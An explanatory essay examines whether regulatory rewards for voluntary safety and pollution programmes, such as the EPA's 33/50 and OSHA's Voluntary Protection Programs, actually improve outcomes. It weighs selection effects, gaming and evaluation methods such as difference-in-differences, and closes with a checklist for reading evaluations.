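# Do regulatory rewards for voluntary safety efforts improve outcomes or invite gaming?

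## What regulators reward and why the results are hard to read

Regulators mostly keep workplaces, factories and aircraft safe by writing rules, inspecting firms and fining those that break the rules. The rules set a legal floor, the safety work every firm must do. Many governments also run voluntary programmes, in which a firm promises or shows safety work above that floor. Many encourage self-reporting too, where a firm tells the regulator about its performance, violations or incidents. In both cases the firm gets something in return. In environmental policy, Vidovic and Khanna (2011) trace the approach to local programmes in Japan in the 1960s. European governments took it up in earnest in the 1970s, and the United States adopted its first voluntary pollution-prevention programme in 1991.

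Researchers disagree about how much the rewards improve safety, partly because members of a voluntary programme can look safer than other firms even if the programme has had no effect.

### The rewards

Public recognition is the cheapest reward for a regulator to give. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched its 33/50 programme, which asked companies to cut their releases of seventeen toxic chemicals. A company that sent a short letter promising a reduction, however small, got a certificate of appreciation signed by the agency's head (Coglianese and Nash, *Government Clubs*, 2008).

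Other rewards offer regulatory relief. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates US workplace safety, removes members of its Voluntary Protection Programs from its list for programmed inspections, which are routine visits planned in advance (OSHA, *Voluntary Protection Programs*). Regulators also reduce penalties for firms that "promptly report and correct violations" (Potoski and Prakash 2004, *The Regulation Dilemma*), as the EPA does under its Audit Policy. A regulator can also waive a rule outright. Under Project XL, an EPA programme of the 1990s, the chipmaker Intel avoided about 30 to 50 permit reviews a year at one Arizona plant.

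Legal protection is usually a safe harbour, a rule that shields a firm from some liability or penalty if it meets stated conditions. A 2018 Ohio law, for example, gives companies a defence against certain data-breach lawsuits if their security programme follows a recognised standard. Some US bills would offer AI developers similar protection.

The official list of rewards can be incomplete. The EPA called its 33/50 program "enforcement neutral", meaning that members would not face less scrutiny from inspectors. Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, followed 319 manufacturing firms from 1989 to 1995 and found evidence that members did face less scrutiny, and that firms joined partly because they expected this. They found no sign that firms joined to win environmentally minded customers, roughly the benefit the EPA had advertised.

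Regulators usually offer these rewards because they have too few inspectors. If some firms can look after themselves, an agency can send its inspectors elsewhere. OSHA and its state partners inspect less than 1 percent of the workplaces they oversee, according to The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*. In 2026 the AFL-CIO, a federation of American trade unions, calculated that OSHA had enough inspectors to reach each workplace once every 191 years, as reported in the Kalmanovitz Initiative's *Kalmanovitz practitioner fellow Debbie Berkowitz Quoted in AFL-CIO Report*.

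Regulators also have less flattering reasons to offer voluntary programmes. The programmes are cheap. The EPA spent $69 million on them in a year, 1.6 percent of its budget, according to Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008). They are also politically easy. *Public Voluntary Programs Reconsidered* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2007) treats them as modest subsidies that governments give when opposition makes stronger regulation infeasible.

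### Which firms join

A firm joins when the reward is worth more to it than the cost of qualifying. Suppose membership is worth $2 million a year to each of three firms. The costs below are also yearly.

| Firm | Cost of qualifying | Net gain from joining | Joins? | Becomes safer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, already qualifies | $0.2 million (paperwork) | $1.8 million | Yes | No |
| B, falls somewhat short | $1.5 million (improvements) | $0.5 million | Yes | Yes |
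| C, the most dangerous | $10 million (improvements) | –$8 million | No | No |

The regulator will publicize that it now has two members, though only B has changed anything. It has given out rewards worth $4 million and got improvements worth $1.5 million in return. The firm with the most harm to prevent still has not joined.

Changing the size of a flat reward has limited benefit, because the firm with the least to do always profits most. If the reward is cut to $1 million, B drops out, leaving only A, and the programme has no effect. If it is raised above $10 million, C joins, but A then makes more than $9.8 million a year in profit for filling in forms.

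In real programmes, unlike in the example, the same reward is worth more to some firms than to others. Relief from inspections is worth most to a firm that expects many of them, and Innes and Sam built their study around this point. So C may value membership at well over $2 million. That could help by drawing in firms with room to improve, or hurt by reducing inspections of the firms that most need watching.

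Qualifying also tends to get harder as the reward grows. Coglianese and Nash compared three EPA programmes and found that the most generous had the fewest members: about 1,300 in 33/50, which offered a certificate, about 550 in Performance Track, which added modest regulatory relief, and about 50 in Project XL, which offered waivers. They attribute this to political risk, because an agency that exempts a firm from the rules will look foolish if the firm then has an accident, so it screens applicants harder as it offers more. Many firms that might have wanted a waiver never applied to Project XL, where an agreement took 26 months on average and the process cost firms about $350,000 per proposal for the earliest projects.

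Finally, Prakash and Potoski point out in *The Voluntary Environmentalists* that a member must choose, after joining, whether to follow the rules or shirk, and that the choice probably depends on whether anyone is monitoring. In the table, B joins and spends its $1.5 million, but it would be $1.5 million better off if it joined and didn't spend the money.

### Why members look safer

OSHA's *All About VPP* reports that the average site in the agency's Voluntary Protection Programs has a rate of serious injury and illness cases 52 percent below the average for its industry. The figure is based on data that members submit. The programme may have made its members safer, they may have been safer before they joined, or their figures may be wrong.

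The programme effect is the change that the scheme causes. A selection effect is a difference between members and non-members that existed before they joined and that the scheme did not cause. It is easily mistaken for a programme effect, as it would be if the three firms had equal workforces and the following injury rates. A has 2 injuries per 100 workers throughout, B goes from 5 to 3 when it joins, and C, which does not join, stays at 12. The members now average 2.5, so the regulator can truthfully announce that their injury rate is almost 80 percent lower than C's. But A and B already averaged 3.5 before the scheme began, so 8.5 points of the 9.5-point gap are selection effect and 1 point is programme effect.

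Suppose instead that B spends nothing on safety and pays a consultant $0.3 million to reclassify its injuries so that the reported rate falls to 3. Every published number is the same as before. This is gaming, which means collecting the reward without making the safety improvement that the regulator meant it to buy. C can also gain this way if making its records look better costs less than the reward, after allowing for the risk of exposure. Firm A is a harder case because its safety is real and its paperwork honest, yet the regulator got no improvement for its money. Whether that counts as gaming depends on what the reward was for, since a reward meant to identify good firms did so in A's case.

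All three explanations apply to the 33/50 programme. Releases of its seventeen chemicals fell by 55 percent between 1988 and 1995, exceeding the 50 percent goal, and many people, including some at the EPA, cited the programme as a success. Harrison's *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs* shows that more than a quarter of the fall came before the programme launched in 1991, because the EPA used 1988 as its baseline. It also reports that firms that never joined cut their releases by 36 percent from 1990 to 1995, compared with 55 percent for members, a difference of 19 percentage points. Members accounted for 58.8 percent of releases in 1990, according to Innes and Sam, so their extra reduction equals about 11 percent of all releases in that year.

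Even the 11 percent may overstate the programme's effect, and Harrison concluded that it did. Firms already planning deep cuts had a strong incentive to join and take credit for them. Two of the chemicals were already being phased out under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, and they accounted for 27 percent of the reductions after 1990.

The quality of the figures is also a problem. Companies estimated their own releases and could report a fall just by changing how they made the estimates. They could also stop reporting a chemical once their use of it dropped below a threshold, which Coglianese and Nash say may explain as much as 40 percent of reported reductions. The EPA did not check whether individual companies kept their promises.

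The 33/50 program at least produced data, even if people dispute what they show. Harrison cites a European Commission study of 137 voluntary agreements, of which 118 did not require firms to report their monitoring results and 47 required no monitoring at all. Workplace safety data can also be unreliable. The AFL-CIO calls underreporting of workplace injuries widespread, and a scheme that rewards low injury rates gives firms another reason to underreport.

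The programme's effect could be larger than Harrison's 11 percent, because his subtraction treats the 36 percent fall among non-members as something that would have happened anyway. If non-members learned cheaper ways to cut pollution from the programme or its members, part of that fall should be credited to the programme. Lyon and Maxwell warn that after the early phases of even a successful programme, it may be impossible to detect any difference between participants and non-participants. Using 33/50 data, Zhou, Bi and Segerson (2020) found in *Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs with Spillover Effects* that ignoring such spillovers can significantly understate a programme's impact. However, releases were already falling before 1991, and something other than the programme must explain that earlier decline.

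### The case for cooperation and the case against

These arguments over numbers reflect two opposing expectations about what happens when a regulator goes easy on firms that seem to be trying. Scholz (1984), in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, set out the hopeful one and its main weakness. A rulebook cannot list every hazard, and an inspector who enforces every line may miss the serious risks while annoying the people who could fix them. A cooperative firm can find a cheaper way to get the same result, and will tell the agency about new problems if it expects help rather than a fine. The agency can also move its inspectors to worse firms.

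Scholz illustrated the weakness with a pollution example that is partly hypothetical and partly drawn from two California cases. Each cell gives the yearly cut in emissions and the firm's yearly cost.

| | Agency is flexible | Agency enforces to the letter |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm complies in good faith** | 100 tons, $2 million | 125 tons, $4 million |
| **Firm evades** | 50 tons, $1 million | 75 tons, $3 million |

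The firm saves $1 million by evading and the agency gets 25 more tons by being strict, regardless of what the other does. If they meet only once, they end up in the bottom right corner, where both do worse than if they had cooperated. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and the standard way out is repetition. An agency that cooperates until the firm cheats, and then punishes it, can make honesty the better choice for the firm. Scholz's strategy is "at once vengeful and forgiving", and is aimed at firms that care about future encounters.

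A little algebra on Scholz's figures gives the chance of discovery needed to keep a firm honest. In the simplest and harshest version, punishment never ends. Cheating saves the firm $1 million each year until the agency finds out, and costs it an extra $1 million each year from then on. If the agency has a chance *q* of finding out in any one year, and the firm discounts future money at a yearly rate *r*, honesty pays only when *q* is greater than *r*. A firm that discounts at 8 percent therefore needs to face a yearly chance of discovery of more than 8 percent. OSHA's overall inspection rate is below 1 percent. Complaints and accidents also trigger inspections, so the real chance of discovery is higher than that, but a programme that rewards its members with fewer inspections lowers it and so weakens the threat that keeps them honest.

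Supporters can reply that most firms are not looking for a chance to cheat. Scholz quotes an estimate by Chester Bowles, who worked in the US price-control agency during the Second World War: about 20 percent of firms will obey any rule, 5 percent will never obey, and the other 75 percent will comply as long as the threat to punish the 5 percent is convincing. Some evidence from outside government also supports this side. Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, studied about 3,700 US facilities and found that joining ISO 14001, a private international standard for environmental management, improved compliance with the law. The main reward for joining is reputation, and members are still subject to government inspection.

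Critics answer that most of the money goes to firms like A for what they would have done anyway. Some environmental advocates go further and see voluntary programmes as an obstacle to mandatory ones, according to Resources' *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work*. The measured effects give the critics a fair amount of support. A review of case studies in Resources (2007) put the effects of environmental programmes at between zero and 28 percent, with 33/50 well above the rest. In a raw comparison of more than 30,000 firms, Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides found that non-participants performed 7.7 percent better than participants, as the trade magazine Environmental Protection reported. Membership may have made firms complacent, or firms with poor records may have joined to deflect criticism, which would be the reverse of the usual selection effect.

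The claim about freeing inspectors is easier to quantify. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, studied an OSHA programme that had assigned some inspections at random, and found that each inspection led on average to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9 percent. Moving an inspection from an exempt firm to a typical workplace in the study would therefore prevent 2.4 serious injuries if the exempt firm is so safe that a visit would prevent none, but it would gain nothing if the exempt firm is just a typical workplace with a good application, and that firm's workers would lose the protection. Johnson and colleagues also found that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by sending its existing inspectors to better-chosen workplaces, without exempting anyone.

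## How to tell whether a scheme changed behaviour

The EPA's 33/50 programme, named for its targets of a 33 percent cut in emissions by 1992 and a 50 percent cut by 1995, is a good case for learning to read an evaluation. Researchers have evaluated it many times, mostly with the same public data, and their estimates of how much joining cut a firm's emissions during the programme run from zero to 66 percent. The data come from the Toxics Release Inventory, a register to which US manufacturers must report their toxic emissions every year. Because reporting is compulsory, the register covers firms that refused to join and the years before the programme began. Evaluators of OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs lack comparable injury data from before sites joined.

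### Baselines and comparison groups

Suppose a regulator launches a scheme in 1991 and measures progress from 1988. Average emissions in the two groups go as follows.

| | 1988 | 1991 (launch) | 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Non-members | 100 | 75 | 55 |

If a regulator announces that a scheme's members have cut their emissions by 50 points, some of that cut may have happened without the scheme. If 25 of those points came before anyone could join, and non-members cut their own emissions by 20 points after launch, that leaves 5 points that membership might explain.

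The last step, called difference-in-differences, compares the change among members with the change among similar non-members over the same period. Here that gives (75 − 50) − (75 − 55) = 5. The change among non-members is used to estimate what members would have done without the scheme, which nobody can observe. The usual check is whether the two groups were moving together before launch, and here both fell by 25 points. This is reassuring but not proof, because members may still have joined with cuts already planned, and non-members may have copied the members.

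The 55 percent fall reported for 33/50 shrinks in the same way. Measured against 1988 releases, Harrison gets 40 percent without the cuts made before launch, 27 percent without those made by non-members, and 9 percent for the members' extra reduction, the same reduction that equals 11 percent of 1990 releases. The EPA had an innocent reason for starting in 1988. It launched the programme in early 1991 and had no later data when it chose the year.

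Canada's ARET, a similar programme launched in 1994, did worse. Each plant could choose its own base year from 1988 onwards. By the end of 1998 members had reported a 67 percent cut, about half of which had happened before the launch. A free choice of base year can also make a plant appear to have cut emissions when it has changed nothing. If a plant's emissions vary between 80 and 120, with an average of 100, it can choose a year at 120 and will then show an average cut of 17 percent.

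Other laws can also cause emissions to fall. Harrison and Werner Antweiler studied Canadian plants that reported to the national emissions register every year from 1993 to 1998, and found that their on-site releases fell by 37 percent. Many commentators credited the publicity. When the two researchers excluded the pulp and paper industry, which faced new regulations, and one Quebec plant that regulators had taken action against, releases from the remaining plants had risen by 7 percent. A comparison group solves this problem only if the new rules affect both groups equally.

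### Who joined

Researchers first asked who had joined 33/50. Seema Arora and Timothy Cason, writing in Resources in 1994, compared about 1,100 firms that joined with some 6,000 that had not. Large firms, heavy emitters and firms in industries that advertise a lot were more likely to join. The EPA's own effort also affected participation, which reached 60 percent among the 555 companies it approached first and consulted at length, but stayed below 15 percent among the thousands it contacted later.

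Participation by heavy emitters helps the programme because they have the most to cut, but it makes the programme's effect harder to measure because they were also under the most pressure to cut anyway. After the first register came out, citizen groups took out a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times* naming the ten worst corporate polluters of land, water and air, and the firms that featured prominently went straight to the EPA with promises.

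Arora and Cason tried to separate the two influences by comparing chemicals instead of firms. From 1988 to 1990, releases of the seventeen targeted chemicals fell by 16 percent and releases of the others on the register by 24 percent. The following year, as the programme began, releases of the targeted chemicals fell by 21 percent and of the others by 8 percent. The comparison is clever because publicity from the register should have affected every chemical on it. It also includes any effect on non-members, who also cut the targeted chemicals faster.

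Comparing the 33/50 chemicals with chemicals outside the programme has a weakness, because other government rules also targeted the 33/50 chemicals. The phase-out of the two ozone-damaging chemicals explains only part of the gap. Innes and Sam cite EPA figures showing that releases of the other fifteen fell by over 45 percent between 1990 and 1996, against 25 percent for chemicals outside the programme. But Bi and Khanna point out in *Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases* (2008), an early draft of a later article, that the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act had also classed the 33/50 chemicals as hazardous air pollutants. Firms could expect strict standards for them by about 2000, and some may have started cutting releases early.

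Innes and Sam found little sign that firms had joined to collect credit for cuts they had already made. Between 1988 and 1990, future members cut their releases by 18.5 percent and future non-members by 35.5 percent. But this difference also weakens the case that the programme caused members' later cuts, because the two groups were already on different trends before launch. Members may have cut faster after 1991 partly because they had more easy cuts left to make.

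### Comparing companies

Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, made the first well-known estimate of the programme's effect, studying chemical firms from 1989 to 1993. They first estimated how likely each firm was to join, given its size, emissions and legal exposure. They then compared members with non-members, using that estimate to correct for the fact that members chose to join. Most later studies used some version of this method. Khanna and Damon found that the programme reduced releases, and Innes and Sam put the estimated reduction at less than 19 percent.

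Shanti Gamper-Rabindran (2006) left out the two ozone chemicals and compared emissions before and after the programme, industry by industry. In most industries, joining did not lower releases, according to *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Voluntary Programs* (Griffiths, Wheeler and Wolverton, 2016). The results also varied with where the waste went, and Bi and Khanna's draft cites her work for the possibility that firms cut their releases simply by recycling more. A plant that sends a drum of used solvent to a recycler no longer counts it as a release, though it uses as much solvent as before. That may still be an improvement, but the EPA had hoped firms would stop producing the waste. Harrison describes a less honest version, in which a plant relabels a waste stream to avoid having to report it.

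In 2007 Martina Vidovic and Neha Khanna studied a wider set of industries from 1991 to 1995. Bi and Khanna explain that the effect disappeared once the analysis accounted for the cuts firms had made before the programme and for changes common to all firms in a given year. Without the second adjustment, researchers can mistake a decline across all firms for an effect of the programme.

Innes and Sam made that adjustment too, and still estimated that joining cut members' releases by more than 45 percent of their 1990 level. They put 70 to 85 percent of that reduction in the first full year, 1992. The speed is a little suspicious, because firms joined in the second half of 1991 or shortly before, and redesigning a production process usually takes longer than that. Firms may have already planned their cuts when they signed up. The first cuts could also have been easy ones that nobody had bothered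 to look for.

A simpler explanation for the size of the estimate may be that Innes and Sam measured releases in pounds, weighted by toxicity, and members were much bigger than non-members. If a large firm goes from 1,000 pounds to 500 and a small one from 100 to 50, both have halved their emissions, but comparing the cuts in pounds would attribute a reduction of 450 to the programme. In their sample, the average member released about 0.9 million weighted pounds in 1990 and the average non-member about 0.12 million. From 1991 to 1995, members cut their releases by 50 percent on average and non-members by 34 percent. Applied to the 1990 amounts, those percentages give cuts of 0.45 million and 0.04 million pounds. The difference of 0.41 million is about 46 percent of the average member's 1990 releases, almost exactly the published estimate, while the difference in percentage terms is only 16.5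 points. This calculation is much cruder than Innes and Sam's model, which adjusts for employment and other differences, but it suggests that the choice of units accounts for much of the result.

The EPA set its 33/50 targets in pounds, so a firm could meet them by cutting large releases of a mild chemical without reducing smaller releases of a more dangerous one. Weighting releases by toxicity shows whether harm fell, and it can reverse the result. In the Canadian register, total releases fell 30 percent between 1993 and 1998, but rose 9 percent when Harrison and Antweiler adjusted for toxicity. The weights seem to matter less for 33/50, at least in Innes and Sam's study, where the results also held for unweighted releases.

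Innes and Sam's other finding, that members got an unadvertised reward, rests on records of Clean Air Act inspections at 1,257 plants. By 1995 membership had reduced inspections by 26 or 37 percent, depending on the statistical model, and the likelihood of an enforcement action by 44 percent. A firm that had faced an enforcement action in 1989 or 1990 was also about 12 percentage points more likely to join. Arora and Cason had earlier found no favouritism among the 23 companies fined under the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1993. Eight of them were members, and those eight paid the highest fines. But members were larger firms, which would probably draw larger fines anyway, and 23 cases are few. Innes and Sam's evidence is better. It also means that a study of emissions alone leaves out one of the programme's drawbacks, that members were inspected less.

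### Comparing plants

A company counted as a member if it signed up, even if only one of its plants took part. In a draft paper, Bi and Khanna matched 1,268 member companies to 5,832 plants and found that only 1,033 of the plants, about 18 percent, had joined. Suppose joining cut emissions by 20 points at those plants and did nothing at the others. If all the plants were the same size, a study that treated every plant of a member company as a member would find an effect of less than 4 points.

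Bi and Khanna (2012) found in *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* that, as this reasoning predicts, emissions fell significantly faster at plants that joined than at plants that did not. The effect was weaker when they measured membership by company instead of by plant. An earlier draft, from 2008, covered 12,463 plants and put the yearly rate of reduction 35 percent higher at plants that joined. It found an effect on the fifteen chemicals that do not damage the ozone layer as well as on the two that do. The plants that joined in 1991 made the largest cuts, while those that joined later did not do significantly better than plants that stayed out.

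Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, also had the list of plants, used the same family of statistical model, and found no significant effect. The clearest difference from Bi and Khanna's study is the comparison group. Bi and Khanna compared participating plants with all other eligible plants, including those whose parent companies had refused to join. Vidovic and Khanna looked only at companies that had joined, comparing 126 plants that had made their own commitment with 1,908 sister plants that had not. From 1991 to 1995, the plants with their own commitment cut releases by 46.3 percent and the sister plants by 42.8 percent.

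They chose this design to remove the effect of the publicity that a company gains by joining, which all its plants share. The design is a good test of whether a plant's own promise added anything once its parent had made one, but a much weaker test of whether the programme worked. A company could keep its promise by cutting emissions at plants that had not signed. If it did, the programme lowered emissions in both groups, and the comparison cancelled out the reduction they shared. The study could also easily miss a modest effect, because the smaller group had only 126 plants. "Not statistically significant" means that chance could plausibly have produced the gap; it does not show that there was no effect.

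The choice of sample also affected the comparison. Vidovic and Khanna needed financial data, so they used companies with publicly traded shares. In that sample, member companies cut their releases by 42.4 percent and non-members by 43.6 percent, so membership was not associated with larger cuts. Across all the companies in the EPA's records, members cut releases by 41.8 percent and non-members by 30.4 percent. Vidovic and Khanna acknowledged that their sample might be unrepresentative and repeated the analysis on a larger one.

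### What happened after 1995

The EPA ended the programme in 1995, so researchers can check whether any gains lasted. In the conference paper *Is there Life after Death?*, Hoang, McGuire and Prakash (2016) followed about 20,000 plants until 2013. Using difference-in-differences, they estimated that joining cut toxicity-weighted releases of the targeted chemicals by 25 percent during the programme, 33 percent from 1996 to 2004, and 28 percent from 2005 to 2013, relative to the years before it began. They measured emissions in logarithms to compare percentage changes, which avoids the problem of setting large members against small non-members.

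Then they tried two other methods. One raised the estimate to 66 percent for the programme years and above 90 percent for the later years. The other gave much weaker effects but failed a standard test of its assumptions. One team's estimates from one dataset thus differed by more than those of most rival studies.

The method that gave 66 percent relies on an instrument, which is something that pushes some firms to join but can affect their emissions in no other way. A researcher can then compare firms that got the push with firms that did not, instead of comparing volunteers with refusers. The instrument here was being among the first 600 or so companies that the EPA invited. Hoang and colleagues argue that it is valid because the EPA chose those companies from *Fortune* magazine's rankings and not for their emissions. Innes and Sam, and Vidovic and Khanna, describe the same group as the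 companies with the largest releases. If they are right, the instrument fails, because newspapers, neighbours and regulators were pressing the biggest emitters to cut emissions whether they joined or not.

Another reason to doubt the 66 percent is that it is much larger than the simple gap between members and non-members. Before any statistical adjustment, that gap was 11 points in the EPA's full company records, 16.5 in Innes and Sam's sample and 19 in Harrison's figures. Correcting for selection should usually shrink the gap, since keen firms are the ones that join, but it can also widen it. Harrison cites an argument from research on energy-saving subsidies that a generous scheme may attract people who would otherwise have done less than average. But 33/50 offered only a certificate and perhaps some leniency from inspectors, so that argument does not adequately explain an adjustment that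 triples or quadruples the gap.

Hoang and colleagues also looked at toxic chemicals that the programme had not targeted. Using their basic method, they estimated that members cut these by 10 percent during the programme, 26 percent in the next period and 58 percent from 2005 to 2013. They interpret this as a spillover, in which firms that learned to prevent one kind of pollution went on to prevent others. That could explain the 10 percent, but it is hard to believe that a letter-writing programme had its largest effect on these chemicals a decade after it closed. More likely, the companies that joined in 1991 differed from the rest in ways that kept widening the gap between the two groups. If so, some of the lasting effect on the targeted chemicals is doubtful too.

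The measures plants adopted give some further evidence of whether their behaviour changed. *How Voluntary Environmental Programs Reduce Pollution* (McGuire, Hoang and Prakash, 2018) studied about 12,000 plants and separated measures that prevent waste from those that recycle, recover or treat it afterwards. Members adopted more of both while the programme ran. After 1995 only their adoption of measures for handling waste afterwards stayed higher, and they shifted from recycling and recovery towards treatment. This fits a lasting but modest change in how plants handled waste, but not the EPA's main hope that the programme would teach firms to keep finding ways to avoid producing it.

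### When the invitation matters more than joining

All of these studies compare firms that accepted the EPA's invitation with firms that ignored it. They can't easily isolate the effect of the invitation itself, because nearly every firm they compare had received one. A smaller programme in Ohio gives some idea of that effect.

In September 2007 the state's environmental agency invited 100 of its largest emitters to join the Tox-Minus Initiative and gave them a month to reply. Members set their own five-year goals and got publicity and technical advice, including site visits whose findings the agency promised to keep from its inspectors. Fifty-three plants on the federal register joined, 44 with an invitation and 9 without. Griffiths and colleagues could therefore compare four groups: invited plants that joined, invited plants that didn't, uninvited plants that joined, and uninvited plants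 that didn't.

The researchers first used matching to pair each member with a non-member that looked about equally likely to join, judging by earlier air emissions, past inspections, industry and whether the plant had been invited. The averages below come from their data, and the falls are calculated from those averages.

| Average air emissions | 2003 (pounds) | 2012 (pounds) | Fall in pounds | Fall in percent |
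|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 members | 1,006,000 | 312,000 | 694,000 | 69 |
| All 264 non-members | 272,000 | 100,000 | 172,000 | 63 |
| 48 matched non-members | 801,000 | 352,000 | 449,000 | 56 |

Compared with all non-members, the members' extra cut was 522,000 pounds, or 6 percentage points. Compared with the matched plants, it was 245,000 pounds, or 13 percentage points. Matching roughly halved the apparent effect in pounds but doubled it in percentage points.

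The study then separated the effect of joining from the effect of being invited. In the matched sample, invited plants that stayed out cut about 708,000 pounds more than plants that were not invited and did not join. For invited plants that joined, the study's estimates add up to a difference of about 890,000 pounds from the same comparison group. On those figures, the invitation letter accounts for about four-fifths of the difference and joining for the rest. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that managers took the letter as a sign that the regulator was watching.

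The finding is plausible but shaky. When Griffiths and colleagues measured emissions in logarithms, neither the invitation nor joining had a significant effect. They suggest that plants that stayed out had no percentage goal to meet and so concentrated on cutting total pounds. But the agency had invited these plants because they were the largest emitters, and large emitters cut more pounds whenever all plants are cutting, so size alone may explain the result. The evidence that joining reduced emissions is slightly stronger when the analysis covers only chemicals regulated under the Clean Air Act. Members cut those chemicals more than non-members did in both pounds and percentage terms, although the percentage result passes only a lenient statistical test.

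Comparing plants just above and below the cutoff for invitations could in principle have shown whether the scheme changed behaviour. The plants ranked 100th and 101st, for example, should be nearly identical except that only one was invited. Griffiths and colleagues considered this comparison but abandoned it because the invitation list did not follow the ranking exactly and too few plants were near the cutoff. They also had to drop plants that no longer reported air emissions in 2012, which removed 78 non-members and only 3 members. Most of the missing non-members had closed, many of them in the recession, and counting their emissions as zero would have made non-members look much better.

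If the Ohio result is right, 33/50 studies that compare members with invited non-members would understate what the EPA's campaign achieved, because the letters would have led both groups to cut emissions. The invitation would also be useless as an instrument for membership, because it would reduce emissions even at firms that didn't join. Regulators might achieve much of what a voluntary programme does by writing to the worst performers and telling them where they rank, without offering rewards.

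### A checklist for reading an evaluation

- Find the date when firms could first join, and set aside any improvement before it. Be wary if members chose their own base year.
- Look for several years of data from before the launch. If members and non-members were already moving apart, later differences prove little.
- Check who counts as a member and who is in the comparison group. A company may have joined when most of its sites did not, and a non-member may have received the same letters and advice.
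- Work out the result in both absolute amounts and percentages. If only one shows an effect, ask whether members were simply larger.
- Ask what the measure leaves out, such as how dangerous each item is, waste that went somewhere else, or sites that closed.
- List the other laws, lawsuits and bad publicity that affected members during the same years.
- If the study uses an instrument, try to think of another way it could have changed the outcome. One good answer is enough to sink the estimate.
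- See whether the effect also appears where it shouldn't, for example in problems the scheme never addressed or in years before it began.
- Read the margin of error before accepting that a scheme "had no effect". With few members, a useful improvement and no improvement can look the same.

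## Public recognition and fewer inspections

The EPA denied that members of its 33/50 programme would face less scrutiny, though they apparently did. Two other US programmes, OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs (VPP, since 1982) and the EPA's Performance Track (2000 to 2009), openly promised members public praise and fewer inspections. An evaluation of such a programme has to consider both whether members became safer and whether skipping inspections did harm. Skipped inspections can do harm, and researchers have roughly measured how much.

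### How a workplace joins VPP

VPP admits individual workplaces, not whole companies. The fullest independent account of it is *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. According to GAO, a site must have run a safety system for at least a year, with committed managers, involved workers, regular searches for hazards, and training. It must also have injury rates below its industry's average, no open enforcement case, and no wilful violation in the past three years. Any union representing the workers must support the application.

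OSHA then sends three to five of its staff for about four days. They check the injury records, interview workers and managers, and walk through the site. Volunteers from other member sites do part of the work, which saves OSHA staff time but means that members help judge one another. The visit is meant to be cooperative, so OSHA's *Voluntary Protection Programs Policies and Procedures Manual* (2026) lets the agency penalise the site for what the team finds only if the site refuses to fix a hazard, the team recommends enforcement, and the head of OSHA agrees.

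Sites that pass usually become "Star" members. They fly a VPP flag, and OSHA takes them off its lists for programmed inspections, which are unannounced and which any one site had only a small chance of receiving. Members send OSHA a self-assessment each year, and a team returns every three to five years for a visit that they can prepare for. OSHA still inspects them after a death, a serious accident or some complaints.

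To expand VPP, OSHA gave its regional offices yearly targets for new members and admitted seven of its own offices. Membership rose from 1,039 sites in 2003 to 2,174 in 2008, when VPP covered more than 885,000 workers. OSHA had planned to reach 8,000 sites. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2004) advised the agency to find out whether its voluntary programmes worked before expanding them further. Managers and workers at the nine workplaces GAO visited for that review credited the programmes with reducing injuries, but GAO considered most of the evidence anecdotal.

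### Do members have half as many injuries?

OSHA officials told GAO that the best measure of VPP's success was its members' injury rates, which were about 50 percent below their industries' averages. OSHA's more recent figure is 52 percent. But sites need a below-average rate to join VPP and stay in it, so these figures alone don't show that the program reduces injuries.

The economist David Levine explained the problem to a House subcommittee. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), he imagined 100 firms with average injury rates that all adopt VPP's methods, and supposed that the methods have no effect. Two years later, some of the firms have had fewer injuries by luck, and only those can join VPP. Their injuries have fallen since they adopted the methods, so even a before-and-after comparison would make VPP look effective.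 A fair study would also have to follow the firms that adopted the methods but failed to qualify.

Luck can matter a lot at small sites. Suppose an industry has 4 injuries per 100 workers a year, and a typical site has 50 workers. It would average 6 injuries every three years. If injuries occur independently, the site has about a 45 percent chance of having 5 or fewer, which would put it below the industry average. Typical sites that pass this test would average 3.8 injuries, or 36 percent below their industry, without being any safer than the sites that failed. At a site with 150 workers, close to the median size for VPP sites in 2008, luck would produce a gap of about 20 percent. That gap would disappear in later years, so luck can't explain a lasting gap of 52 percent. More likely, most members were already safer than average when they applied.

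OSHA has also made the test easier to pass. Until 2008 a site had to compare its three-year rate with the latest average for its industry. Since then it has been able to use the most favourable of the last three annual averages. If the industry's rate fell from 4.4 to 4.2 to 4.0, a site at 4.3 would now pass. Some small sites can also leave out their worst year in four.

The injury figures are unreliable. GAO compared the rates that sites reported with those that OSHA's teams noted on their visits, and found discrepancies at 35 percent of the sampled sites for which it had both. One site had reported a rate of zero when the true rate was 1.7. The teams weren't always able to check the rates, because in almost 80 percent of cases the regional office hadn't obtained the approval needed to see workers' medical information. Some workers also told GAO that managers used VPP's injury targets to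 press them not to report injuries.

Four years later, auditors at OSHA's parent department found much the same. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Voluntary Protection Program* (2013) reported that injury rates in 38 of 63 site evaluations differed by more than half from the figures in employers' annual reports. The auditors chose the 63 evaluations by judgement, so the proportion may not hold for all members. Bad records probably don't explain the whole gap between members' reported injury rates and the average. For members to be no safer than average, they would have to leave out more than half of their injuries, on top of whatever other firms leave out.

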